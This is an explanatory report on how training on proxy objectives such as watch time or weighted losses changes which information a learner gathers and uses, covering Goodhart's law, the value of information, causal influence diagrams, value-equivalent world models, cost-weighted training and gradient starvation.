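# How proxy objectives affect which information a learner uses

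## What is a proxy objective, and where can a learner lose information?

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that designers train a learning system on because they cannot measure what they actually want, which is called the intended objective. For example, a school that wants its pupils to understand mathematics grades them on a test, and a video platform that wants satisfied viewers trains its software to increase the number of minutes they watch. Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, explained that people care about a true objective that is hard to compute or estimate, so they construct an approximation that holds locally and optimise that instead.

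A bad proxy can make a learner do the wrong thing. It can also change which information the learner gathers, keeps, uses and learns from. This second effect is harder to notice, because a learner that ignores a fact may produce good outputs until a case arises where that fact matters.

### Training on a proxy

According to its help page, YouTube's recommendation system has two goals: to help each viewer find videos they want to watch, and to maximise long-term viewer satisfaction. Server logs don't record whether the system meets this intended objective, but they do record watch time for every viewer and every video. Tubefilter (2017), a trade publication, quoted a paper in which YouTube's engineers described the proxy objective they used for ranking as generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression (one showing of one video to one person).

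The recommender's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to show. After a viewer finishes a pasta recipe, the policy might give another recipe a 60% chance of appearing next and a football clip a 5% chance. The policy is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters.

Gradient descent is the usual way to set those parameters. A loss function scores how wrong the network's output is. The gradient measures how fast the loss would change as each parameter changed, and gradient descent moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, a toy network might have a single parameter $w$, which is also its prediction of how many minutes someone will watch. If $w$ is 3, the viewer watches 9 minutes, and the loss is the squared error $(w-9)^2$, then the slope is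 $2(3-9)=-12$, and a step size of 0.1 moves $w$ to $3+1.2=4.2$. If the slope were zero, $w$ would stay at 3, however informative the observation might look to a person.

Reinforcement learning works from a reward instead of a known right answer. The learner tries something, receives a number, and shifts its policy towards whatever earned more: a recommender shows a clip, counts the minutes, and makes similar choices more likely if the count was high. For language models that answer questions, *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) gives the quantity to maximise as

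$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D,\;o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\,[\,r(o,a)\,].$$

The objective is the average reward $r$ when a question $q$ and its reference answer $a$ are drawn from the dataset $D$ and the policy $\pi_\theta$ produces an output $o$. Because the outputs come from the policy, an answer that the policy never produces never receives any reward.

An outcome reward depends only on the final result. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text puzzles in which obstacles such as a locked chest block the exit of a room. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it gets out within the step limit, and no reward for good moves along the way.

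Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from an automatic check. If a model is asked for 17 × 24, a short program compares its final answer with 408 and returns 1 or 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other domains that allow this, including formal proofs, code with unit tests, and games with a winner. Even an exact check is a proxy. The same guide notes that code can pass every test and still be wrong, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that such rewards measure quality only in a narrow sense.

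### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Pressure to raise the measure favours any method that raises it, including those that do nothing for the underlying goal.

The standard examples involve people gaming a rule. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) retells how French officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for each rat tail in 1902. Thousands of tails came in, but live rats were found without tails, and some residents bred rats for the money. John and colleagues use "proxy failure" to mean a divergence between proxy and goal, which can be partial. They argue that optimising an imperfect proxy creates pressure towards this divergence even when nobody is gaming the rule. Machine-learning researchers have begun to model that pressure formally.

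YouTube's recommendations originally favoured videos that attracted clicks. As YouTube recounted in 2021, somebody looking for Wimbledon footage might click on several promising thumbnails and find only people in their bedrooms talking about the match. Each of those clicks still raised the proxy. In 2012 the company brought in watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube reasoned at the time that people who watch more are happier with what they have found. By 2021 it recognised that viewers can regret the time they spend, so it also estimated "valued watchtime", which counts only videos that a viewer would rate four or five stars.

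*Agentic AI* (2026) gives a less flattering account of the switch from clicks to watch time. It points out that watch time converts directly into advertising, and leaves open whether watch time tracks satisfaction better than clicks did.

### Four places where a fact can drop out

A recommender trains on watch time, and one of its viewers often watches angry arguments about football to the end, then wishes she had gone to bed. Someone pursuing the intended objective would want to know about her regret, but the recommender can lose that information at four points.

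The platform may never collect information about whether the viewer was satisfied. The log shows only that she stayed to the end, which in this case is misleading, so somebody has to ask her to find out more. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey that asked randomly chosen users how well a video matched their interests. Meta compared the answers with its existing rules for inferring interest and found that the rules had a precision of 48.3%, so viewers confirmed fewer than half of the matches the rules identified. This gives only a rough idea of the gap between watch time and satisfaction, because the rules didn't rely on watch time alone and a match with someone's interests is itself a proxy for satisfaction.

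Surveying every viewer is not practical. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) notes that behavioural signals are plentiful and easy to gather, while questionnaire answers are sparse but closer to what people feel. YouTube fills in missing answers with a model that predicts how each viewer would have responded. The model can only use what the platform already knows about a viewer, so it will miss her regret if that regret leaves no trace in her behaviour.

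Suppose that she does answer, with one star, and the platform stores the answer. The fact may still be missing from the network's representation, the list of numbers into which the network turns each viewer and video. If two different situations $x$ and $x'$ get the same numbers, $\phi(x)=\phi(x')$, every later step that works from those numbers must treat them alike. Many different situations produce the same raw watch time. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* that watch time depends on the length and popularity of a video and on the user's habits. Three minutes of a three-minute clip and three minutes of an hour-long lecture look identical unless the system also keeps the length. They instead record how a watch time ranks among those of comparable users and videos. Length is easier to account for than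 some other factors. Meta found that a good match between viewer and video also depends on audio, production style, mood and motivation, and a representation that holds only the topic cannot separate a calm discussion of a sports match from a shouted one.

A network can also represent a fact and produce exactly the output it would have produced without it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) has a tiny worked case. The inputs are three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$, and three internal units compute $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0. Anybody who inspects the unit that computes $i+j$ will find that sum perfectly encoded, yet overwriting that unit changes nothing. (The inputs themselves still matter, through the middle unit.)

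Something similar happens in real networks. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a probe, a separate classifier, to read grammatical properties from BERT's internal state, then erased each property and measured word-prediction accuracy again. The probe could tell where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet erasing that information left word prediction at 94%. Erasing detailed part-of-speech information cut it from 94% to 12%, while erasing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and then simply carried them forward. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*,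 found a related gap when matching networks by how they would respond to further training. Internal measurements helped predict the response within a training run, but gave no demonstrable advantage in finding a matching network from another run.

Finally, a signal can reach the learner during training without changing any parameter. If the loss contains only watch time, the one-star rating contributes nothing to the gradient. The same thing can happen less obviously in the puzzle experiment. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used a common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same problem several times. The algorithm updates the parameters using the difference between each attempt's reward and the group's average. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the difference is +0.75 for the successful attempt and −0.25 for each of the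 others. If all four attempts fail, every difference is zero and the parameters don't change, even if the model repeatedly tried the key in a broken lock.

This kind of loss isn't always permanent. In experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the pre-training games contained the right change of tool in only 1 of 232 relevant decisions. No run on the ordinary budget learned it, but 15 of 20 runs with four to eight times the budget did. A missing update isn't always a fault, either. YouTube deliberately holds back some survey answers from training to check its predictions against them.

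### What it means to attend to information

A learner attends to a piece of information if that information affects its output. We can test this by changing only that information and checking whether the output changes. For example, we could run the recommender twice on the same viewing history, once with a one-star rating and once with a five-star rating, and compare the rankings. If they are identical, the recommender does not attend to the rating, at least for that viewer.

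The word "attention" can cause confusion, because transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain numbers called attention weights. These set how strongly each position in a text draws on every other position. A large weight is some evidence that a word mattered to the prediction, but not proof. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, showed that very different sets of weights could give effectively the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found that weights are only a noisy predictor of an input's importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention counts as explanation depends on how one defines explanation, and that the artificial weights did badly on a simple diagnostic.

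Later work has mostly strengthened the case for caution. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports that, in a transformer trained on a number-theory problem, the input with the largest causal effect received almost no attention weight, while one of the two most heavily weighted inputs was not among the ten that had the largest effects. Dangal and Shakya raised the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24% in several small language models and saw no consistent improvement, though they confirmed the increase only at short distances (*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, 2026). *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in models that read images, which often attend to the right region of a picture and still answer wrongly.

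An attention weight describes one step of the calculation. The vector it multiplies may carry little information, later layers may cancel its contribution, and the same information may reach the output by another route. Changing the input tests all the routes together.

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) ran this kind of test with pairs of pictures. For example, they used an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs, and asked how many legs the animal had. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answered correctly on 138 of 197 normal pictures and on 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138, it gave the same answer after the edit. In about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar count, a middle layer still contained the true one, which a probe could read with high confidence.

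An unchanged output is evidence of a fault only if the change to the input should have affected it. Zhou and colleagues also blurred pictures step by step, and they point out that keeping the same answer can be justified if enough of the picture is still legible. The ostrich edit changes the correct answer, so the output should have changed too.

### One failure or several

This report uses "selective filtering of training signals" as a working definition for some of the ways a learner can lose information, namely those in which its current state or the proxy score determines which signals produce an update. The term is not an established name for a failure. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026), for example, uses "selective filtering" for a deliberate technique that skips problems a model nearly always or almost never solves, because they teach it little. The all-failed group in the puzzle experiment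 fits the working definition because the policy's success rate determines which groups can update it. A survey that nobody sent does not obviously fit, unless the recommender's earlier choices caused that.

It is therefore an open question whether the four losses are one failure or several that look alike from outside. If they all come from optimising an imperfect proxy, a better proxy should repair them together. Meta's experience gives some reason to doubt this. The company had to collect survey answers, train an additional model on them, and then include that model's score in the ranking formula. The answers could not affect what anybody saw until the last step was complete. After that, a test on more than 10 million users showed 5.4% more high survey ratings and 6.84% fewer low ones.

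## Which information does an objective make worth learning?

A recommender trained on watch time may never learn whether its viewers regret what they watched. This could be because the training went badly, or because knowing about regret would not have increased watch time. We can tell these cases apart by calculating how much a piece of information is worth under a given objective.

### The value of information

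Suppose a news site decides whether to show each article. Two independent coin flips determine whether an article is catchy or dull and whether it is accurate or inaccurate. The site receives a reward of 0 for hiding an article and either +1 or −1 for showing it.

If the pay depends on accuracy, a site that cannot tell which articles are accurate earns 0 on average, whether it shows everything or nothing. If it can tell, it shows only the accurate half and earns $\tfrac12\times 1+\tfrac12\times 0=0.5$ per article. The difference, 0.5, is the value of information, which is how much the best achievable average score rises if the decision-maker can observe something before choosing.

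If the pay depends on catchiness instead, knowing whether an article is accurate is worth 0. An accurate article is as likely to be dull as an inaccurate one, so the site earns nothing extra by checking. The articles and available actions are the same in both cases, and only the objective has changed.

Better information is worth more. A fact-checker who is right 80% of the time would be worth 0.3 per article to the site that is paid for accuracy, because half of all articles pass the check and each one that passes pays $0.8-0.2=0.6$ on average. If each check costs more than 0.3, the site does better without it.

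The value of information also depends on what else the decision-maker can see. Suppose the site's pay depends only on catchiness, but the site can observe only accuracy. If 80% of inaccurate articles are catchy and only 20% of accurate ones are, observing accuracy is worth 0.3, which the site gains by showing the inaccurate articles and hiding the accurate ones. So a learner can attend closely to accuracy and use it to promote inaccurate articles. Once the site can also observe catchiness, accuracy is again worth nothing.

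A fact can even affect the score and still not be worth learning. Suppose a site scores +1 for showing a catchy article and −1 for showing a dull one, with 0.2 added if the article is accurate and subtracted if it isn't. A catchy article then scores 1.2 or 0.8, so the site should always show it, and a dull one scores −0.8 or −1.2, so the site should always hide it. A site that can already see catchiness gains nothing by checking accuracy, because the answer never changes what it should do. If the accuracy term grows to 1.5, the answer sometimes changes the decision, and checking raises the average score by 0.25 per article. Designers who try to repair a proxy by adding a small term for what they really want could run into this problem. It is less severe for a site that ranks articles against each other, since even a small term can separate two equally catchy articles.

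Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, measure how much a piece of information could be worth under any objective. They allow any non-negative payoffs and take the largest possible ratio between the best average payoff with the information and the best without it. In one of their examples, a used car is equally likely to be good or a lemon. If buying a good car or declining a lemon has a payoff of 1 and a mistake has a payoff of 0, a buyer who cannot tell them apart averages 0.5 and a buyer who has the car inspected gets 1. The ratio is 2, and no other payoffs make it larger. Checking an article's accuracy has the same structure, so under some objective it would double the site's score. Under the catchiness objective with independent coin flips, the ratio is 1, so checking accuracy does not raise the score.

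### Reading incentives from a diagram

Calculating the value of information requires exact probabilities and payoffs, which designers seldom have. But they often know what affects what, and this is sometimes enough to tell whether a piece of information is worth learning.

A causal influence diagram is a graph without loops whose arrows stand for causal effects. It has decision nodes for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what the agent maximises, and ordinary nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision means the agent can observe the node at the other end before choosing. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), an early paper on the method, considers a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The right number depends on physical activity, which the system cannot measure. The person's step count gives useful information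 about activity, but an estimate of walking distance does not. An estimate calculated from the step count, for example, would add nothing to the count. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still uses these diagrams to formalise the problem in its title.

We can see whether an observation can be useful by tracing the paths that information might take from it to the utility. What the agent already observes can open or close a path. Suppose a video's topic affects advertising revenue only by changing how long people watch. Knowing the topic then helps us predict revenue, but not once we know the watch time. Similarly, two effects of a common cause help us predict each other only until we know the cause.

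By contrast, a path through a common effect is closed until we observe the effect or something downstream of it. Suppose a video can hold a viewer because it is good or because it is shocking, and these two qualities are unrelated. Once we know that she stayed to the end, learning that the video was not good makes it more likely that it was shocking. If every path between two nodes is closed, the nodes are d-separated, and neither gives any information about the other.

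Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use this to give a test for the value of information. Take a diagram with one decision $D$, and a node $X$ that the decision does not affect. Add an arrow from $X$ to $D$, so that the agent can observe $X$. Then $X$ is worthless if

$$X \perp U^D \mid (\mathrm{Pa}^D\cup\{D\})\setminus\{X\},$$

where $U^D$ is the set of utilities that the decision can affect and $\mathrm{Pa}^D$ is everything the agent observes. In words, observing $X$ is useless if the decision and the agent's other observations close every path from $X$ to those utilities. Earlier researchers had proved that this condition guarantees a value of zero. Everitt and colleagues proved the converse, that whenever a path stays open, some choice of probabilities and payoffs on the same diagram makes $X$ worth something. So nobody can improve on the test by looking at the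 graph alone.

If a news site is paid for catchiness and the two coin flips are independent, no path in the diagram connects accuracy to pay, so knowing accuracy is worthless whatever the numbers are. The 0.2 bonus for accuracy adds an arrow from accuracy to pay. Knowing accuracy can then have value, although it has none with these particular numbers.

Everitt and colleagues say that a policy responds to a variable $X$ if forcing $X$ to a different value, while keeping the policy fixed, would change the agent's decision in at least one situation. There is a response incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to it. This is close to the test for whether a learner attends to something, but it concerns optimal policies rather than a particular trained network. The graphical version of the test removes the arrows into the decision from observations that fail the value-of-information test.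 If no chain of arrows then leads from $X$ to the decision, there can be no response incentive on $X$.

A predictor can have an incentive to respond to a fact even when learning that fact would not improve its predictions. In an example from *Agent Incentives*, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and that quality affects their grades. Gender has no effect on grades in this imaginary cohort, so the best predictor can ignore it. Race is not an input, but the predictor can still have an incentive to respond to it, because an applicant of a different race might have gone to a different school. Adding race as an input would not improve the predictions, since the school already provides all the information that race could give about the grade. If the university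 stops using the school as an input, the predictor can no longer respond to race, but adding race would then improve its predictions.

Information can also be valuable but unavailable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors have broken beyond repair. The altitude is still worth knowing, but the pilot cannot respond to it. A platform that wants to satisfy its viewers but never surveys them is in a similar position.

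### What the diagrams leave out

All of this concerns optimal policies. Carey and colleagues write that incentives predict behaviour imperfectly, and that the prediction assumes the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals. A trained network may not be, because it may come to rely on an easy cue that works fairly well before it learns a harder one that would work better. People also depart from the optimum, because they look for what they believe is relevant and may be wrong about it.

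The graphical tests also give only yes-or-no answers. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the tests cannot compare the strength of two incentives and that somebody must know the causal structure in advance. This second requirement is easier to meet for the parts of the diagram that designers build themselves, such as what the system observes and what it is rewarded for, than for the parts that describe a viewer's mind.

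Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two more limits in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. The tests above assume a single decision, and extending them to several agents is difficult because the others may react. For instance, an adversary who knows you have learned something may act more cautiously and leave you worse off than before. They also say it is an open question when a system has an incentive to use one observation as a proxy for another variable. This gap matters for the study of proxy objectives because a watch-time recommender presumably relies on many such proxies.

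The negative results are more useful in practice. If no open path connects a fact to the proxy, no amount of data or computing power will make that fact worth learning for the sake of the proxy, whereas we can conclude much less when an open path exists.

### What a model of the world can omit

Some reinforcement learners plan ahead using a model of their environment, which predicts the reward and next state that follow each action. A traditional way to train such a model is to make its predictions of the next state as accurate as possible. But a model with limited capacity cannot predict everything well, so it matters which errors remain after training.

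Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that a model need only be right about what the learner will use it for. Their definition starts from how a planner evaluates a policy $\pi$. Let $v(s)$ be a guess at how much reward will follow from state $s$. The planner improves the guess with an update called the Bellman operator:

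$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\,].$$

Here $A$ is the action the policy picks, $r(s,A)$ is the immediate reward, $S'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and set of functions $v$ if they produce the same updates for all of those policies and functions.

For example, suppose an angry video yields 3 minutes of watch time and leaves a viewer calm 10% of the time and agitated 90% of the time. If calm and agitated viewers both go on to watch for another 10 minutes, then with $\gamma=0.9$ the update is $3+0.9\times10=12$. A model that wrongly predicts a 50% chance of each mood gives the same 12. It is therefore value equivalent to the correct model for this function and policy, and the planner does no worse by using it, even though its predictions about people's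 moods are badly wrong.

If we instead score the future by satisfaction, with 10 points for a calm viewer and 2 for an agitated one, and keep the immediate reward at 3, the correct update is $3+0.9\times(0.1\times10+0.9\times2)=5.52$. The wrong model gives $3+0.9\times(0.5\times10+0.5\times2)=8.4$. The error that was harmless under watch time now makes the angry video look much better than it is.

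The more policies and functions a model has to get right, the fewer models qualify. Grimm and colleagues proved that if a model must be right for all policies and functions, only the true model qualifies, provided the learner can represent it. They also bounded how quickly the set of qualifying models shrinks. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, the probabilities of moving between states have 360 degrees of freedom. If the policies together cover all four actions, getting five independent functions right leaves at most 200 degrees of freedom, and getting ten right leaves none.

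Their experiments compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict the next state. Both learned from data collected by a random policy. The tasks included moving between four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. Planning with the value-equivalent models produced better policies, and the gap was largest when the models had the least capacity. So leaving out information can be an advantage, at least when the reward is what the designers want.

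Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, went further and considered only functions that are the true long-run value of some policy. A model qualifies if it predicts those values correctly. Many different models can now qualify, even if the requirement covers every possible policy. To see what they can omit, split each state into two parts, $x$ and $y$, and suppose that $y$ makes no difference to the value of any policy:

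$$v_\pi(x,y)=v_\pi(x).$$

A model can then give the feature $y$, which might be the background of a picture, any behaviour. Grimm and colleagues proved that if a model gets the value of every policy right, planning with it still produces an optimal policy for the real environment. They also showed that, under mild assumptions, the training loss of MuZero, a well-known planning algorithm, puts an upper limit on the model's error in these values. A change to MuZero based on this idea gave a small but significant improvement on Atari games.

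"Optimal" here means optimal for the reward the learner was given. If that reward is catchiness, and accuracy affects neither current nor future reward, then accuracy belongs to $y$. The learner can plan optimally using a model that is completely wrong about which articles are true. If the site later decides to reward accuracy, that model may contain nothing useful for the new objective.

The condition is strict, however, because $y$ must not affect the value of any policy. If misled readers cancel their subscriptions after six months, and the reward counts subscriptions over several years, accuracy affects long-run value and the model has to represent it in some form. Measuring a proxy over a longer period may therefore require the model to include some facts it would otherwise neglect. The theory also doesn't require a model to omit anything. The true model always qualifies, so what a particular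 learner leaves out depends on its capacity and training as well as its reward.

### When the right costs teach the wrong lesson

The problems described so far arise because the objective differs from the intended one. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which the objective assigns the right penalty to each kind of error, but training on it still gives worse results.

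Autor and colleagues consider a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, where a false alarm is an inconvenience but a missed case may kill somebody. Engineers often build such differences into the loss function, so if doctors judge a miss to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it counts 99 times as much. This practice assumes that training on the human's objective gives the best performance by that objective, which Autor and colleagues call the aligned learning premise. They compared it with training the network on an ordinary loss and adjusting its predictions afterwards to account for how much worse a miss is.

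They explain the difference by separating two things that the loss function rewards. One is choosing what to predict, given what the network has learned. The other is learning to tell the X-rays apart in the first place. (The separation is a way of modelling the network, and Autor and colleagues do not suggest that it literally works in two stages.)

Suppose that the network has learned enough to put the probability of pneumonia in a given X-ray at $q$. It must output a prediction $p$. The standard loss, called cross-entropy, is $-\log p$ if the patient has pneumonia and $-\log(1-p)$ if not. With a weight of $w$ on pneumonia, the expected loss is

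$$-wq\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p).$$

To find the best prediction, set the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero:

$$-\frac{wq}{p}+\frac{1-q}{1-p}=0,$$

and therefore

$$p=\frac{wq}{wq+1-q}.$$

Without extra weight, $w=1$ and the best prediction is the probability $q$ itself. With $w=99$, a probability of 0.1 becomes $9.9/(9.9+0.9)=0.917$, and a probability of 0.5 becomes $49.5/(49.5+0.5)=0.99$. A probability of 0.01 becomes exactly 0.5, so a system that diagnoses pneumonia whenever the output exceeds 0.5 will diagnose it in every patient whose chance of pneumonia is above 1%. This is the right threshold if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so weighting gives the correct incentive for choosing a diagnosis.

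The same rule works for more than two classes. The prediction for class $y$ is $w_yq_y$ divided by the sum of these products over all classes. We can also invert the formula to recover $q$ from $p$, so the weighting by itself destroys no information. A network that learned perfectly would do equally well under either method.

To a doctor, an X-ray with a 0.5 probability of pneumonia is very different from one with a 0.9 probability, but the weighted predictions are 0.99 and 0.999. Because both are close to 1, the network gains little by learning to tell the two X-rays apart. If only pneumonia has any weight, it gains nothing, because the best prediction is always 1 whatever the X-ray shows. This is the same problem the news site had.

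Suppose the network learns to split a group of X-rays, half of which show pneumonia, into two equal groups with pneumonia rates of 10% and 90%. By the formula, this lowers the average loss by 53% under the ordinary loss. Under the 99-to-1 loss, it lowers it by only 31%, even when the network makes the best possible predictions before and after the split.

The comparison can go the other way for rare conditions. If 1% of the X-rays show pneumonia, and the network learns to separate a small group with a 10% rate from a large one with a 0.1% rate, the ordinary loss falls by 34% and the weighted loss by 57%. The weighted predictions for the two groups are 0.917 and 0.09, so the weighting spreads the outputs apart. Autor and colleagues similarly note that weighting can strengthen the marginal incentive at extreme probabilities, and that it could conceivably give the best incentives where initial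 learning is very easy. The theory shows that cost weights can weaken the incentive to learn, but whether they do in a given task depends on which distinctions the network still has to learn.

### The experiments

Autor and colleagues tested this on two standard tasks. For the first, they used a public collection of 112,120 X-rays with labels for up to fourteen chest diseases. They kept the 91,324 images with a single label, counting "no finding" as a label, and trained a 121-layer network for 40 passes through the training data. For the second, they further trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small pictures with 10 and 100 classes.

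In each experiment, Autor and colleagues gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. They trained one group of networks with these weights and another without them, then used the formula above to adjust the second group's predictions. They scaled the weights so that a model that knew only how common each class was would start with the same loss under both methods. They repeated each procedure five times and compared each run's best result on test images. The main measure was the weighted loss, which the first group had trained to minimise. They also measured classification utility, which depends only on the final diagnosis or label.

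| Class given extra weight | Share of training data | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights applied afterwards | Reduction in loss | Gain in classification utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.3% | 0.805 | 0.749 | 6.96% | 5.82% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 1.2% | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.49% | 0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 2.4% | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.22% | 2.25% |
| Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) | 10.5% | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.40% | 0% |
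| Cat, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.10% |
| Maple tree, CIFAR-100 | 1% | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.94% |

Applying the weights after training gave a lower average loss in every case than training with them, even though that loss was the objective the networks trained with weights had been optimizing. For pneumonia, it was lower after every pass through the data and in every run. For every class except infiltration, the worst of the five runs weighted afterwards had a lower loss than the best of the five trained with the weights.

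The effect on decisions was smaller. The diagnosis depends only on which side of a threshold the prediction falls, so many improvements in the probabilities don't change it. For infiltration, loss barely improved and classification utility did not improve. For cats, utility rose only from 0.988 to 0.989 despite the 27.3% improvement, because both methods already labelled nearly everything correctly.

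Engineers also use weights to compensate for classes that are rare in the data, regardless of how serious the mistakes are. Autor and colleagues tried this on the X-rays, weighting each class in inverse proportion to how common it was. Applying these weights after training again did better than applying them during training, with a loss 3.73% lower and a classification utility 4% higher.

### Is it really about incentives?

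Autor and colleagues discuss a rival explanation from statistics, that weighted training might do worse because it makes poor use of the data. By the Gauss–Markov theorem, if every observation in an ordinary regression is equally noisy, giving some of them extra weight makes the estimates less precise. The same thing could be happening here. Pneumonia images make up 0.3% of the training set, but with a weight of 99 they carry about 23% of the total weight, so the network's estimates depend heavily on a few hundred pictures.

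They reply that networks trained with the weights clearly beat the unadjusted predictions of networks trained without them. If unweighted training were simply better, it would win even without the adjustment afterwards.

This reply is weaker than it looks because the unadjusted predictions are aimed at a different target. A network that outputs 0.1 for a 10% chance of pneumonia will score badly on a loss for which the best output is 0.917, however good its 10% estimate is. Autor and colleagues make a similar point in an appendix, noting that the raw comparison doesn't separate badly fitted predictions from the information behind them. The statistical explanation concerns the quality of that information, and it is consistent with everything in the table.

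In an earlier study, *Modeling Machine Learning*, three of the same researchers (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) trained networks on the simpler question of whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, with relative weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 on the pneumonia cases. The outputs closely matched what the formula above predicts, so they were correct given what the networks had learned. But a network trained with the 0.7 weight scored better on the 0.99 loss, after its predictions were adjusted, than a network trained on that loss. Caplin and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the networks learned optimally for the loss they were trained on ($p=0.0014$).

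However, the losses differed by less than 0.4% (0.01365 against 0.01370). Autor and colleagues take the contrast with their own results as a sign that the problem grows with the number of classes. This may be right, but the earlier study also averaged the predictions of several networks to remove random noise from training. If much of the harm from weighting is noise, averaging would shrink it too. Nobody seems to have separated these two explanations, and doing so would probably take an experiment that varies the number of classes and the amount of averaging independently.

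Caplin and colleagues also found that the networks behaved as if learning had a cost and they stopped when further learning was no longer worth it. This describes the pattern in the results, not a cost the networks actually bear. The pattern fits the incentive explanation, and the test could easily have gone against that explanation, because any other pairing of the three weights with what the networks learned under them would have contradicted the pattern.

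Whichever explanation is correct, engineers who know the costs of different mistakes can train on the ordinary loss for these tasks and apply the costs afterward. Earlier researchers had mostly debated whether putting costs into training made much difference, and here it did some harm. Applying them afterward also lets engineers change the costs without retraining.

This remedy works only because the ordinary loss trains the network to estimate the probability of pneumonia. Adjusting the predictions can move a threshold, but two X-rays to which the network has assigned the same probabilities will get the same prediction under any weights. Likewise, a news site that has trained only on catchiness cannot recover accuracy by reweighting its scores, and would have to collect the fact-checks.

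## Why do neural networks settle on easy cues?

An objective creates no incentive to learn information that it doesn't reward. But neural networks also neglect information that would improve their scores, especially when an easier cue already predicts most of the right answers. Suppose a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training photographs show a waterbird in front of water or a landbird in front of land. Designers want the answer to depend on the bird, which is called the core feature. The background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but that designers don't want the network to use. Networks trained on such photographs rely heavily on the background and misclassify many ducks in fields.

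### How an easy cue uses up the signal

A network that chooses between two answers usually outputs a single score $f$, here positive for a waterbird and negative for a landbird. If the correct label $y$ is +1 or −1, the margin $m=yf$ is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. The usual loss is the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes:

$$\ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m}).$$

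The size of its slope is how hard an example pulls on the score:

$$\left|\frac{d\ell}{dm}\right|=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

This pull is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. If the network is confidently wrong, with a margin of −5, the pull is 0.993. The gradient for each parameter is the pull multiplied by that parameter's effect on the score. So an example with a margin of 5 has about 1/75 of the influence on every parameter that it had at the start, whichever cue produced the margin.

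For example, let the score be $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where the background gives $x_1=3y$ and the bird gives $x_2=y$. Both cues are perfectly reliable, but the background is three times as strong. If both weights start at 0 and gradient descent takes very small steps, $w_1$ grows three times as fast as $w_2$. When the margin reaches 5, $w_1$ is 1.5 and $w_2$ is 0.5, so the background contributes 4.5 of the 5. With a blank background, $w_2$ would have reached 2.6 in the same time and would still be growing about ten times as fast as it does with the background present.

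*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) takes its title from an existing name for this effect. It defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified network with two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked. The features in that network stay fixed during training, so the network still has the starved feature but responds to it less.

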